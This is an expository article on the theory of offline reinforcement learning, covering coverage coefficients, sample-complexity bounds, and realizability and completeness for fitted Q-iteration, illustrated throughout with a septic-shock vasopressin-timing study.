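# Offline reinforcement learning under constraints and the limits of learning from fixed data

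## The problem of learning a policy from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that looks for good decision rules using only records of past decisions and their results. Reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions, where each choice affects both the immediate result and the situation in which the next choice is made. Most of its algorithms learn by trial and error, but an offline algorithm cannot try out decisions itself. An older name for the field is batch reinforcement learning.

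Offline reinforcement learning is of interest where trial and error is impractical. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) lists clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as examples, all of which are hard to simulate accurately because people are part of the environment. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) argues that most real-life reinforcement learning problems are offline, because experimenting is often unsafe, illegal or expensive.

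Septic shock, a life-threatening complication of infection, is a typical case. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and may then add a second drug, vasopressin. Clinical trials offer little guidance on when to add it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used the electronic records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to derive a rule for starting vasopressin.

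### The decision process

The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the septic shock study, each step lasts an hour. The state includes 14 time-varying readings, such as vital signs and laboratory values. The action is whether to start vasopressin, and the reward combines death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, blood lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose.

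"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the patient got there. This is a strong assumption about a sick person, and theorems about MDPs apply to patients only to the extent that it holds. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, which appraises the vasopressin study for clinicians, object that the 14 readings leave out recent trends and earlier treatment, so two patients who need different care can look the same to the model. A similar study of steroid dosing, *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, concedes that intensive-care records are unlikely to satisfy the assumption strictly.

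A policy π is a rule that assigns to each state a probability for each action. Its expected return is the average total reward it collects, with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Kalimouttou and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 69 hours away counts about half as much as one now. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly how far ahead rewards matter to the policy, which here is 100 hours. According to Murray and colleagues, the reward was −20 for a death and +1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, and they worry that many small rewards could outweigh the penalty for dying. Discounting supports this concern, because a penalty of −20 at hour 120 counts as only about −6 when valued from the first hour.

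Two functions break the return down by situation. The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onward under policy π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s first and following π after that. Since the future after one step is just the same problem from a new starting point, Q^π satisfies the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V^π(s′)]

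In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. The best possible policy, π*, has an action value Q* that satisfies a similar equation, with the best next action in place of the one π would take. It is convenient to write the right-hand side of that equation as an operation on functions. The Bellman operator T takes any guess f about action values and returns an updated guess:

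(Tf)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of f(s′, a′)]

Q* is the only function that T leaves unchanged, and each application of T multiplies the largest gap between two guesses by at most γ. So with known P and r, repeating the update from any starting guess converges to Q*, and choosing the action with the highest Q* in each state gives an optimal policy.

One more object matters a great deal when the data are fixed. The occupancy measure d^π(s, a) records how often policy π visits each state-action pair, discounted over time and scaled to sum to one:

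d^π(s, a) = (1−γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The return is then the average reward under d^π, divided by 1−γ. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same return, and a policy's occupancy measure shows which state-action pairs the dataset must contain for us to evaluate the policy.

### What the records contain

The dataset is a list of tuples (s, a, r, s′), each recording a state, the action somebody took, the reward, and the next state. The vasopressin study allows hospital stays of up to 120 hours, which give at most 120 tuples each, so 3,608 patients give at most about 433,000. The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the data. Here it is a mixture of many clinicians' habits, and nobody has written it down. The recorded state-action pairs come from the data distribution μ. Most of the theory treats the tuples as independent draws from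 μ. Jiang and Xie call this a simplification, since successive hours of one patient's stay clearly depend on each other.

In online learning, the algorithm chooses its own actions and so shapes its own data. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the offline setting from off-policy learning, where an algorithm reuses old data but also keeps collecting new data. They warn that methods built for off-policy learning often fail when the new data stop. If an algorithm overrates an action while it can still collect data, it tries the action, gets a worse result than predicted, and lowers its estimate. With a fixed dataset, it cannot test the action, so the error remains.

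Hospitals can collect new data by running a trial. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes one that assigns 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho to start vasopressin when the dose of the other drugs reaches either a lower threshold or one four times higher. The trial compares two rules chosen in advance, whereas offline learning searches through a huge number of rules, and clinicians need not have followed any of them.

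Imitation learning also works from fixed records, but it trains a policy to predict what the expert would do in each state, and in its basic form it ignores the rewards. In the vasopressin study's external data, clinicians started the drug in 31% of patients, and an imitator would try to reproduce that. The study's learned rule would have started it in 87%. The offline approach is attractive because it can depart from what clinicians did, but a policy that does so relies on the parts of their records with less data. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that copying may be enough if the data come from a near-optimal expert.

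### From dynamic programming to offline learning

Dynamic programming, which dates from the 1950s, repeats the Bellman update with a known P and r. This is impractical in a hospital because nobody knows P and there are too many states to store a number for each. Approximate dynamic programming, a separate subject by the 1990s, addresses the problem of too many states by searching for Q* within a restricted class F of candidate functions, such as linear functions or neural networks of a given shape.

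Fitted Q-iteration (FQI), which Ernst and colleagues published in 2005, deals with both. It starts from any function f₀ in F. In round k, it computes for each tuple in the dataset the target r + γ max over a′ of f_{k−1}(s′, a′), a one-sample estimate of the Bellman update. It then picks as f_k the function in F that fits those targets best in squared error. After many rounds, it outputs the policy that takes the highest-valued action in each state. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the deep reinforcement learning algorithm DQN is an approximate version of FQI under suitable conditions. "Batch" was the usual term in 2019. The tutorial by Levine and colleagues used "offline" a year later, and that term is now the common one.

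### Learning, evaluation and cost limits

Such a dataset can be used for policy learning, which aims to find a policy whose return is close to J(π*), or for off-policy evaluation, which estimates J(π) for a given policy π. Yin and colleagues give the example of doctors who have to judge a heuristic treatment plan that no algorithm produced. More often, evaluation is used to check a policy after it has been learned. Kalimouttou and colleagues derived their rule from the California records and then estimated its value on 628 further California patients and on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

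In a constrained Markov decision process, each tuple also includes a cost c, for instance c = 1 for every hour of dangerously low blood pressure. The expected discounted cost, J_c(π), is defined like J(π). The task is to find the policy with the highest J(π) among those with J_c(π) ≤ τ, where τ is the cost limit.

One could instead subtract the cost from the reward, but then someone has to decide in advance how much benefit offsets a given harm, and the −20 and +1 above show how awkward that is. Leaving harm out altogether is worse. *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*, a study of sedation, reports that offline reinforcement learning without constraints had a hard-constraint violation rate of 4.2% and chose unsafe actions 8.1% of the time. But limiting the cost means the learner must also estimate J_c(π) from the same records, for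 a policy nobody has followed.

### How much data is enough

The theory's guarantees take the form that, with probability at least 1−δ, the policy learned from n samples is within ε of optimal. The required n is the sample complexity. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that learning from hospital data needs this kind of guarantee, because a method that performs well on average can still produce a bad policy in a particular case.

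For FQI, Chen and Jiang prove that the following number of samples is enough, with ε measured as a fraction of the largest possible return:

n = O( C ln(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)⁴) )

Here |F| is the number of candidate functions, and C is the concentrability coefficient, which measures how well the data cover the states and actions that policies might reach. The result also assumes that F satisfies Bellman completeness, which is a much stronger condition than it looks.

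In this formula, n grows polynomially in the effective horizon, C and 1/ε, and only logarithmically in |F|, which is what researchers mean by "sample-efficient". The number of states does not appear. If n grew in proportion to it, learning would require far too much data. Even if each of the 14 hourly readings took just ten levels, there would be 10¹⁴ possible states, and the California records could cover only a tiny fraction of them. Exponential growth in the horizon would also be unmanageable, since a yes-or-no choice every hour for 120 hours allows more than 10³⁶ sequences of actions.

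The logarithm comes from bounding the errors of many estimates at once. If a quantity between 0 and 1 is estimated by averaging n independent records, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of an error larger than ε by 2exp(−2nε²). With |F| such quantities, the probability that at least one estimate has an error that large is at most the sum of these bounds, 2|F|exp(−2nε²). Setting this sum equal to δ gives n = ln(2|F|/δ)/(2ε²), so going from a thousand candidates to a million requires less than twice as much data for the same ε and δ.

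A polynomial bound can still be very large. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1−γ)⁴ is already 100 million, over 200 times the number of hourly records in the California data, before accounting for ε or C. This is an upper bound for the worst case, and real problems may need much less data, but the theorem does not certify the vasopressin rule.

### Two worlds with the same data

An upper bound shows that some algorithm succeeds with n samples. Showing that no algorithm can succeed with fewer, however much computation it uses, requires an information-theoretic lower bound. The usual proof constructs two environments that require different actions but produce the same or nearly the same data. An algorithm has access only to the data, so it must behave in nearly the same way in both environments and do badly in at least one.

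The simplest case has one decision and two drugs. Drug A always gives a reward of 1/2. Drug B gives 1 in the first of two possible worlds and 0 in the second. The hospital has only ever used A, so in both worlds every record in the dataset shows A with a reward of 1/2. Because the data are the same, any algorithm picks B with the same probability p in both worlds. Its expected loss relative to the better drug is (1−p)/2 in the first world, where B is better, and p/2 in the second, where A is better. The two losses add up to 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4, however many records of drug A the dataset contains.

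Steier states more generally that when the data do not cover what the target policy does, making the coverage coefficient infinite, no method can improve policies consistently without further assumptions. Such assumptions are common in practice. If the two drugs are chemically similar, for example, a model might predict the effect of B from that of A, but the prediction is only as good as the assumed similarity. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a study of herbal prescriptions, makes the same point about its own estimates for treatments that rarely or never appear in its records, and it restricts the learned policy to levels of treatment that clinicians had used.

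Usually the hospital has tried drug B a few times, so the two datasets differ slightly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this difference. It is zero for identical distributions and adds up over independent records. By a standard lemma that Chen and colleagues use throughout their monograph, if the divergence between the two datasets is at most β, any procedure for telling the worlds apart errs with probability at least (1−√(β/2))/2 in one of them. When β = 0, this bound is 1/2, the error rate of random guessing.

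Now suppose a share q of the records concern drug B, and each drug either works (reward 1) or fails (reward 0). Drug A works with probability 1/2. Drug B works with probability 1/2+ε in one world and 1/2−ε in the other, so choosing the wrong drug lowers the expected reward by ε. Only the records of B help distinguish the worlds, and each adds at most about 21ε² to the divergence for ε up to 1/4. By the lemma, an algorithm that picks the right drug with probability above 3/4 in both worlds needs more than about 1/(43qε²) records in total. For ε = 0.1, that is about 230 records if one in a hundred concerns B, and about 23,000 if one in ten thousand does. The factor 1/q is the simplest example of a coverage coefficient.

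## Coverage and the policies the data can inform

In a single choice between two drugs, coverage depends only on the share of records for each drug. In a sequence of decisions, early choices also determine which states come up later. A dataset can therefore have many records of both drugs but none from patients in the states that a new policy would lead to.

### The density ratio

For a policy π, the density ratio compares how often the policy visits a state-action pair with how often the data contain it:

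w_π(s, a) = d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

If the ratio is 1 everywhere, the data look as if π had produced them. A ratio of 10 means π visits the pair ten times as often as it appears in the data, and an infinite ratio means π visits a pair that never appears there. If π never visits a pair and the data don't contain it, the ratio is counted as zero. Distribution shift is the general name for a ratio other than 1.

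As long as the ratio is finite, it converts averages over the data into averages over what π would experience:

J(π) = E_μ[w_π(s, a) r(s, a)] / (1−γ)

Putting the cost c in place of r gives J_c(π), so the same ratio governs what the records can reveal about harm.

Prediction errors convert in the same way. If a fitted function has an average squared error of e over the data, its average squared error over the situations that π encounters is at most e times the largest density ratio. Chen and Jiang use this step in their analysis of fitted Q-iteration, which is why their sample bound is proportional to C. The squared error of a regression on n records falls roughly as 1/n, so if some situations are ten times as common under π as in the data, the same accuracy can require ten times as many records.

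### Covering every policy or only the best one

The all-policy coefficient C is the largest density ratio that any policy has at any state-action pair:

C = max over π, s and a of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

The single-policy coefficient C* considers only the optimal policy:

C* = max over s and a of d^π*(s, a) / μ(s, a)

C* is at most C, because π* is one of the policies in the maximum that defines C. It is also at least 1, because d^π* and μ both sum to one, so d^π* cannot be smaller than μ everywhere.

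A small example shows how far apart they can be. A doctor gives an arriving patient drug A or drug B, which moves the patient permanently to the state "after A" or "after B". The doctor then keeps choosing between the drugs every hour. With γ = 1/2, the arrival state makes up half of any policy's occupancy, and the later states make up the other half. Suppose the doctors gave A to 80% of arrivals and split their later choices evenly, and let μ be their occupancy measure. Suppose also that the optimal policy always gives A.

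| State and drug | μ | Highest occupancy under any policy | Ratio to μ | Occupancy under π* | Ratio to μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, A | 0.40 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Arrival, B | 0.10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| After A, A | 0.20 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| After A, B | 0.20 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After B, A | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| After B, B | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

So C = 10 and C* = 2.5. If the doctors had given A to every arrival, C would be infinite, because the records would contain no arrival who got B. But C* would fall to 2, because more of the data would cover the optimal policy's actions. A finite C guarantees a finite C*, but this example shows that the reverse is false.

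Chen and colleagues also describe a clipped version of C*, which caps the optimal policy's occupancy at 1/S, where S is the number of states:

clipped C* = max over s and a of min{d^π*(s, a), 1/S} / μ(s, a)

With three states the cap is 1/3, and the coefficient in the example drops from 2.5 to about 1.67. The difference is much larger when there are many states. Suppose there are 1,000 states and four actions, the data are spread evenly over all 4,000 state-action pairs, and the optimal policy spends nearly all its time in one state. C* is then close to 4,000, even though evenly spread data are good for learning, while the clipped coefficient is 4. The clipped coefficient never exceeds C* and can be as low as 1/S. Many of the bounds in Chen and colleagues' monograph hold with either version.

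Chen and Jiang's definition for fitted Q-iteration is stricter than C. It compares μ with the distribution of state-action pairs at each time step separately. In the example, a policy can reach "after B" at the second step and give A there with probability 1, so the ratio is 1/0.05 = 20. An occupancy measure is a weighted average of these one-step distributions, so the stepwise coefficient is at least as large as C. Pushforward concentrability is stricter still and compares μ with every transition probability P(s′ | s, a). According to *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it is always an upper bound on concentrability and can be larger by any factor.

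A single rare pair can make the maximum ratio very large. *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage* (Liu, Viano and Cevher, 2023) discusses a variant that averages the squared ratio under μ. For the optimal policy in the example, this average is 1.875, while the maximum is 2.5. Another variant in the paper depends only on the errors that functions in F can make, and compares the average of f − Tf under π with its typical size under μ. It can stay finite even if π visits pairs that are missing from the data, provided that any candidate function that is wrong on those pairs is also wrong somewhere in the data.

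### Feature coverage

Linear models use a different notion of coverage. They write Q(s, a) as a weighted sum of d features φ(s, a), so the learner has to find only d weights. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) defines feature coverage as the condition that the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix E_μ[φφᵀ] stays above a positive constant. This eigenvalue measures how well the data cover the least-covered direction in feature space. If it is zero, some change to the weights leaves every prediction on the recorded pairs unchanged, so regression cannot determine the weights uniquely.

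Suppose a model of the two-drug example uses two features, one that equals 1 when the drug is A and one that equals 1 when it is B. The matrix is then diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the two drugs' shares of the data, 0.65 and 0.35. The smallest eigenvalue is 0.35, and the best possible value is 0.5. If the doctors give A to every arrival, the smallest eigenvalue is still 0.25, even though C is infinite and nobody has recorded the state "after B". So good feature coverage does not imply a finite C.

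A finite C also does not imply feature coverage. Adding a duplicate of the first feature makes the smallest eigenvalue zero but leaves C at 10. When every state-action pair has its own feature, however, the eigenvalues are the entries of μ, so a smallest eigenvalue of λ guarantees that C is at most 1/λ. In the example, this bound is 20.

Feature coverage and a correct model are enough for ordinary linear regression but not for offline reinforcement learning. Che reports a theorem by Wang and colleagues that even when every policy's value function is linear in the features and the data cover all feature directions, any algorithm can need on the order of (d/2)^H samples, where H is the number of steps.

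### A tree that no dataset can cover

A hospital that lacks records of drug B could have collected some. Chen and Jiang consider such counterexamples trivial because they depend on an adversarial choice of data. Their Theorem 4 shows that in some environments the learner fails even with the most favourable data distribution.

The environment is a tree of depth H, where H is 1/(1−γ) rounded down. At each node above the leaves, each of |A| actions leads to a different child, so the tree has |A|^H leaves. Only the leaves give rewards. Each gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, except for one leaf that gives 1 with probability 1/2+ε. There are |A|^H such environments, which differ only in which leaf this is.

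To do noticeably better than a random policy, the learner has to find the good leaf. Discounting shrinks the leaf rewards only by a constant factor, about 1/e, so the difference is still not negligible. Telling a good leaf from an ordinary one takes on the order of 1/ε² visits, just as with the two drugs, and visits to one leaf give no information about the rest. The problem is the same as finding the best of |A|^H slot machines, for which the standard lower bound is on the order of |A|^H ln(1/δ)/ε² samples. This bound holds even for a learner that explores freely and chooses where to go next based on what it has seen.

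The lower bound for exploration also applies to offline learning. All the environments share the same deterministic transitions, so an exploring learner knows how to reach any node. It could therefore collect data from any distribution μ and run any offline algorithm on that data, which makes every combination of a data distribution and an offline algorithm a special case of exploration.

A poor function class does not cause the difficulty. Chen and Jiang give the learner a class F that contains Q* for every tree in the family, and a second class that contains all the Bellman updates of the functions in F. The representation conditions therefore hold exactly. The classes are also small in the sense that matters for sample bounds, since ln|F| is only H ln|A|.

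With four actions and 20 steps, which corresponds to γ = 0.95, ln|F| is about 28, but the tree has 4²⁰ leaves, or about 1.1 trillion. For ε = 0.1, the number of samples is on the order of 110 trillion.

This is consistent with the upper bound for fitted Q-iteration, because C is also very large. The leaves' shares of the data add up to at most one, so at least one of the |A|^H leaves has a share of at most 1/|A|^H. Some policy reaches that leaf with certainty, so C, measured step by step, is at least |A|^H for every possible μ.

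This makes coverage a property of the environment as well as of the data. In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) define coverability as the smallest C that any data distribution could achieve. They prove that it equals the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the highest probability with which any policy can reach the pair. In their setting, this sum is taken at each time step, and coverability is the largest of these sums. If μ has coefficient C, the highest probability at each pair is at most C times μ(s, a), so the sum over all pairs is at most C. A data distribution proportional to these highest probabilities achieves equality.

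The same calculation with occupancies gives 6 × 0.5 = 3 for the two-drug example. The doctors' records have C = 10, so better data collection could reduce C by at most a factor of about three. In the tree, a policy can reach any leaf with probability 1, so the sum over the leaves is |A|^H.

C* can still be small in the tree. If half the records come from someone who always walks to the good leaf, C* is about 2, and a cautious algorithm needs few samples. But whoever collected those records must already have known where the good leaf was. Theorem 4 excludes this by fixing the data distribution before an adversary places the leaf.

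### Many images, few hidden states

A large number of action sequences does not by itself make coverage impossible. The tree is hard because its branches never rejoin. Jiang and Xie give the example of a process with two actions and a single state that always leads back to itself. Over 20 steps there are about a million action sequences, but all of them pass through the same state, so data with equal shares of the two actions have C = 2. Methods that reweight whole trajectories do not benefit from this, and their variance still grows exponentially.

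Chen and Jiang describe a more realistic favourable case, in which a few hidden states generate many different observations. Their example is a video game in which the player moves between the cells of a grid and sees only images. The images may all be different, but the cell determines what can happen next. If Z is the set of hidden states, there is always a data distribution with C at most |Z| × |A|, however many images there are. For a grid with 100 cells and four actions, this bound is 400.

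This is because a policy can influence the images only through the hidden states. The distribution of images under any policy is a weighted average of |Z| fixed distributions, one for each cell. A dataset sampled uniformly over cells would contain each image at least 1/|Z| times as often as it appears under any policy. With actions also chosen uniformly, it would contain each image-action pair at least 1/(|Z||A|) times as often. Such a dataset might be impossible to collect, because some cells may be hard to reach. Chen and Jiang instead construct μ as an equal mixture of at most |Z| image distributions that actual policies produce, again with uniform actions. They choose these so that every other policy's distribution is a linear combination of them with coefficients between −1 and 1, which gives the same bound.

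Xie and colleagues extend this to irrelevant parts of the state that change over time but not in response to actions, such as the weather in the background of a camera image. Adding them does not increase coverability. If a few underlying conditions drove the septic patients' 14 hourly readings, the 10¹⁴ possible combinations would not prevent coverage. But these results require the current observation to reveal the relevant hidden state, and Murray and colleagues doubt that it does in the vasopressin data.

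Low coverability means only that a good dataset could exist. Xie and colleagues prove that an online algorithm can take advantage of low coverability without knowing which distribution would produce such a dataset, provided that F is Bellman complete. An offline learner benefits only if its data happen to come from a distribution close to that one.

### Data from a policy chosen in advance

Whether they do depends on who collected the data and how. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, study the case where someone must pick a data-gathering policy before knowing anything about the environment and then stick to it. This is a natural arrangement when an ethics board has to approve the policy first. For episodes of H steps, S states and A actions, they prove that even with the best such policy, the number of episodes needed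 to find an ε-optimal policy is at least on the order of

A^min(S−1, H) ln(1/δ) / ε²

Their proof adapts the combination lock problem. In a typical lock, a row of states leads to a reward at the far end, one action in each state moves the learner forward, and every other action leads to a dead end. With 20 states in the row and four actions, a policy that picks actions uniformly at random opens the lock on average once in 4²⁰ episodes. A policy that favours some actions does worse in the worst case, because the combination may consist of the actions it neglects. Xiao and colleagues show that choosing uniformly is the best option.

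The number is the same as for the tree, but for a different reason. A good data distribution exists for this lock, but no policy fixed in advance can be relied on to produce it. The lock has 21 states and 84 state-action pairs, so a dataset spread evenly over the pairs would have a C of at most 84. If the learner could draw records directly from chosen pairs, as in a simulator, a number of samples polynomial in S, A and the horizon would be enough.

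Xiao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, starting from a good policy does not help. Even if the data-gathering policy is already within 2ε of optimal, getting within ε requires the same exponential number of episodes. For example, if the reward behind the lock is small, every policy is nearly optimal, but the remaining improvement still requires the combination.

The bound is close to the best possible. With uniformly gathered data, estimating the transition probabilities and planning with them succeeds with A^min(H, S) episodes, up to polynomial factors. The problem is therefore manageable when either the horizon H or the number of states S is small.

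Clinicians know a good deal about their patients and adapt to them, so the theorem doesn't describe their situation. Their records may cover a near-optimal policy far better than random choices would. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Che considers single-policy coverage a fair description of practice and gives data from human drivers as an example. Xiao and colleagues point out that most of the promising benchmark results come from datasets produced by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, which they call an unrealistic way to collect data. Data from human drivers clearly covers competent driving, but C* is defined relative to the best policy, and it can be infinite if that policy takes actions that no expert tries.

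### Whether coverage can be measured

C* depends on the optimal policy, which the learner is trying to find. In the two-drug problem with a single decision, C* is 1/μ(a*), where a* is the better drug. If the hospital has only ever used A, then C* is 1 if A is better and infinite if B is better. The records are identical in both cases, so no statistical test can determine whether they cover the better drug.

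C is also hard to measure. Computing it requires the occupancy of every policy, which depends on the unknown transition probabilities, and the value of μ at the rarest pairs, where estimates are worst. If a pair never appears in n records, its share may be zero, which makes C infinite, or slightly below 1/n, in which case C may be finite. With a few dozen states, counting records gives a reasonable picture of coverage, but in the septic shock records almost every possible state has a count of zero.

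Checking whether the data cover one given policy is easier. Steier recommends estimating density ratios or ridge leverage scores before trying to improve a policy. A leverage score measures how unusual a feature vector is compared with those in the data, so a high score marks a decision with little support in the records. When coverage looks poor, Steier advises estimating a range for the policy's value and delaying deployment until more data are available. These checks are useful warnings, but they depend on the chosen features. With only the two drug features, leverage scores would not reveal that the state "after B" is missing from the records.

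Even crude comparisons can help assess coverage. The learned vasopressin rule would have started the drug in far more of the external patients than clinicians did, so the two must differ for at least 56% of them. Coverage could still be adequate, since similar patients may have received the drug, but evaluating the rule depends heavily on those patients.

A designer can also improve coverage by restricting the policies the learner can choose. The maximum in C then runs over fewer policies. According to Xie and colleagues, some algorithms need coverage only for this smaller class, although fitted Q-iteration needs it for all policies. In the two-drug example, ruling out drug B on arrival reduces C from 10 to 2.5, but the learner can then never discover whether B would have been better.

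## What the class of value functions must contain

Good coverage helps only if the learner can generalise from the recorded situations to similar ones. A table with one entry for each state-action pair does not generalise at all, and the sample bound for fitted Q-iteration (FQI) is very large for the class F of all such tables. The bound grows in proportion to ln|F|, which is about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ in the septic shock example, with 10¹⁴ possible states, two actions and ten possible values for each entry.

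In a large state space, the learner therefore chooses from a smaller class F, whose functions link the values of different states. For example, if F consists of linear functions of the 14 hourly readings, each action has only 15 weights, and data from every patient who received that action help determine them. But a smaller class may leave out functions that the algorithm needs.

### Realizability and completeness

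F satisfies realizability if it contains Q*. It satisfies Bellman completeness if, for every function f in F, the updated function Tf is also in F.

For a finite class, completeness implies realizability. Each application of T multiplies the largest gap to Q* by at most γ, so repeated updates never return to an earlier function before they reach Q*. A finite class that contains all these updates must therefore contain Q*. However, a realizable class may not be complete, and FQI can fail when it isn't.

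To write FQI compactly, let L(f; g) be the average over the dataset of

(f(s, a) − r − γ max over a′ of g(s′, a′))²

In round k, FQI chooses the f in F that minimises L(f; f_{k−1}). With unlimited data and no restriction on f, the minimiser would be Tf_{k−1}. If F does not contain that function, the regression returns the closest function in F, and the errors can build up from round to round.

In a simple example, a process has two states and a single action. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero, so Q* is zero everywhere. F contains every function that has some value θ in state 1 and twice that value in state 2. F is realizable, because θ = 0 gives Q*. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the data contain both states equally often, which makes C at most 2. If FQI starts from θ = 1, the target in both states is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the best fit within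 F is θ = 1.08. Each further round multiplies θ by 1.08, so after 30 rounds the estimates are about ten times their starting size and still growing. Jiang and Xie trace this kind of divergence to a 1996 paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, and stress that it occurs even with unlimited data, exact optimisation and a class with a single parameter.

Completeness is the stranger condition because adding functions to a class can break it, as the same process shows. A class that contains only the zero function is complete. Suppose we add one function, with value 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Its update has the value 1.8 in both states and is not in the class, so the class is no longer complete. If FQI starts from the added function, it stays there forever, because that function is closer to the targets than the zero function is. Adding all the remaining functions on the two states makes the class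 complete again.

Enlarging F never makes realizability worse. But as Van der Laan and Kallus (2025) point out in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, a richer class can approximate the true value function better and still violate completeness more, because it must also represent the updates of all the new functions. In supervised learning, a richer model at worst needs more data, but here replacing a small neural network with a larger one has no guaranteed benefit, even with plenty of data.

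### The double-sampling problem

A learner could search F directly for a function that satisfies the Bellman equation, instead of iterating. The Bellman error of f is the average of (f − Tf)² under μ. If μ covers every pair, only Q* has a Bellman error of zero. Tf is unknown, but the learner can compute L(f; f), which uses the same function for the prediction and the target.

Unfortunately, L(f; f) estimates something else. Fix a pair (s, a) and let y = r + γ max over a′ of f(s′, a′) be the target. The next state is random, so y is random too, and its mean is Tf(s, a). Writing f − y as (f − Tf) + (Tf − y) and squaring gives

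E[(f − y)²] = (f − Tf)² + Var(y)

since the cross term averages to zero. If s and a determine the reward, all the variance comes from the next state, and averaging over the data gives

E[L(f; f)] = E_μ[(f − Tf)²] + γ² E_μ[Var(max over a′ of f(s′, a′))]

The second term is smaller for functions that assign similar values to all possible next states, whether or not those values are right. Suppose a patient receives a drug and has improved an hour later with probability 1/2. The reward is then 1 if the patient has improved and 0 otherwise, and the record ends. Each patient contributes one data point from each hour. With γ = 0.9, the correct value in the first hour is 0.45. A candidate function can match Q* in the first hour but assign later values that are closer together than the correct 1 and 0.

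| Candidate | Value if improved | Value if not | Bellman error | Variance term | L(f; f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1013 | 0.1013 |
| Compressed values | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0313 | 0.0253 | 0.0566 |

Minimising L(f; f) selects the wrong function. More data will not help, because these are already the averages for an unlimited dataset.

Ordinary regression also has a noise term, but it is the same for every candidate and so does not affect which one fits best. Here the noise depends on the candidate, because the candidate determines the targets. In 1995 Baird proposed a remedy, known as double sampling, which draws two independent next states from the same state-action pair, computes a target from each, and multiplies the two prediction errors. The expected product is exactly (f − Tf)². This works in a simulator, and Chen and Jiang note that realizability can then be the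 only condition on F. It is not possible with hospital records, because a hospital cannot observe the same patient going through the same hour twice.

If transitions are deterministic, the variance term is zero and the problem disappears. In the two-state process above, minimising L(f; f) would find θ = 0 immediately, even though FQI diverges.

### Subtracting the variance

FQI avoids double sampling by keeping the targets fixed within each round. The variance of the targets is then the same for every candidate, as in ordinary regression, but each round requires Tf_{k−1} to be in F.

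A minimax variant estimates the variance and subtracts it. The best possible prediction of the target y from s and a is Tf, and the squared error that remains is exactly Var(y). So the learner fits the targets with a second class of functions, G, and treats the smallest error it can achieve as the variance. It then chooses the f in F that minimises

max over g in G of [L(f; f) − L(g; f)]

In the drug example, if G contains the updates of both candidates, the subtraction leaves 0 for Q* and 0.0313 for the compressed values, so the learner chooses correctly. In general, G must contain Tf for every f in F. If Tf is missing for some f, the method overestimates the variance for that f, subtracts too much, and can make a bad function look perfect.

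Setting G = F restores the original completeness condition. Chen and Jiang show that if FQI converges to a function, that function also solves the minimax problem with G = F. If the minimum is above zero, FQI has no fixed point and keeps oscillating.

A separate G is easier to construct because it must contain the updates of functions in F but not of its own functions. In the two-state process, F can consist of the zero function and the misleading function if G also contains the constant function 1.8. The misleading function then has a positive estimated error, so the learner picks the zero function. The drawback is that minimax problems of this kind can be difficult to tune with neural networks, as Jiang and Xie report, while practitioners have spent years making iterative methods like FQI reliable.

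### What the sample bound predicts

Recall Chen and Jiang's sample bound for FQI under completeness:

n = O( C ln(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)⁴) )

ε is again a fraction of the largest possible return. Their bound for the minimax variant is the same, except that |F||G| replaces |F|. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves that realizability and completeness are not enough when the data cover only the optimal policy, so C has to cover all policies.

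Take C = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a log term of 20. With δ = 0.05, that log term corresponds to about 24 million candidate functions. The bound is then

10 × 20 / (0.01 × 0.0001) = 2 × 10⁸

records, before the unknown constant. In return, the policy loses at most one step's maximum reward over an effective horizon of ten steps.

Halving ε multiplies this number by four, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 multiplies it by 16. The number is only an upper bound, so FQI may still succeed with a million records.

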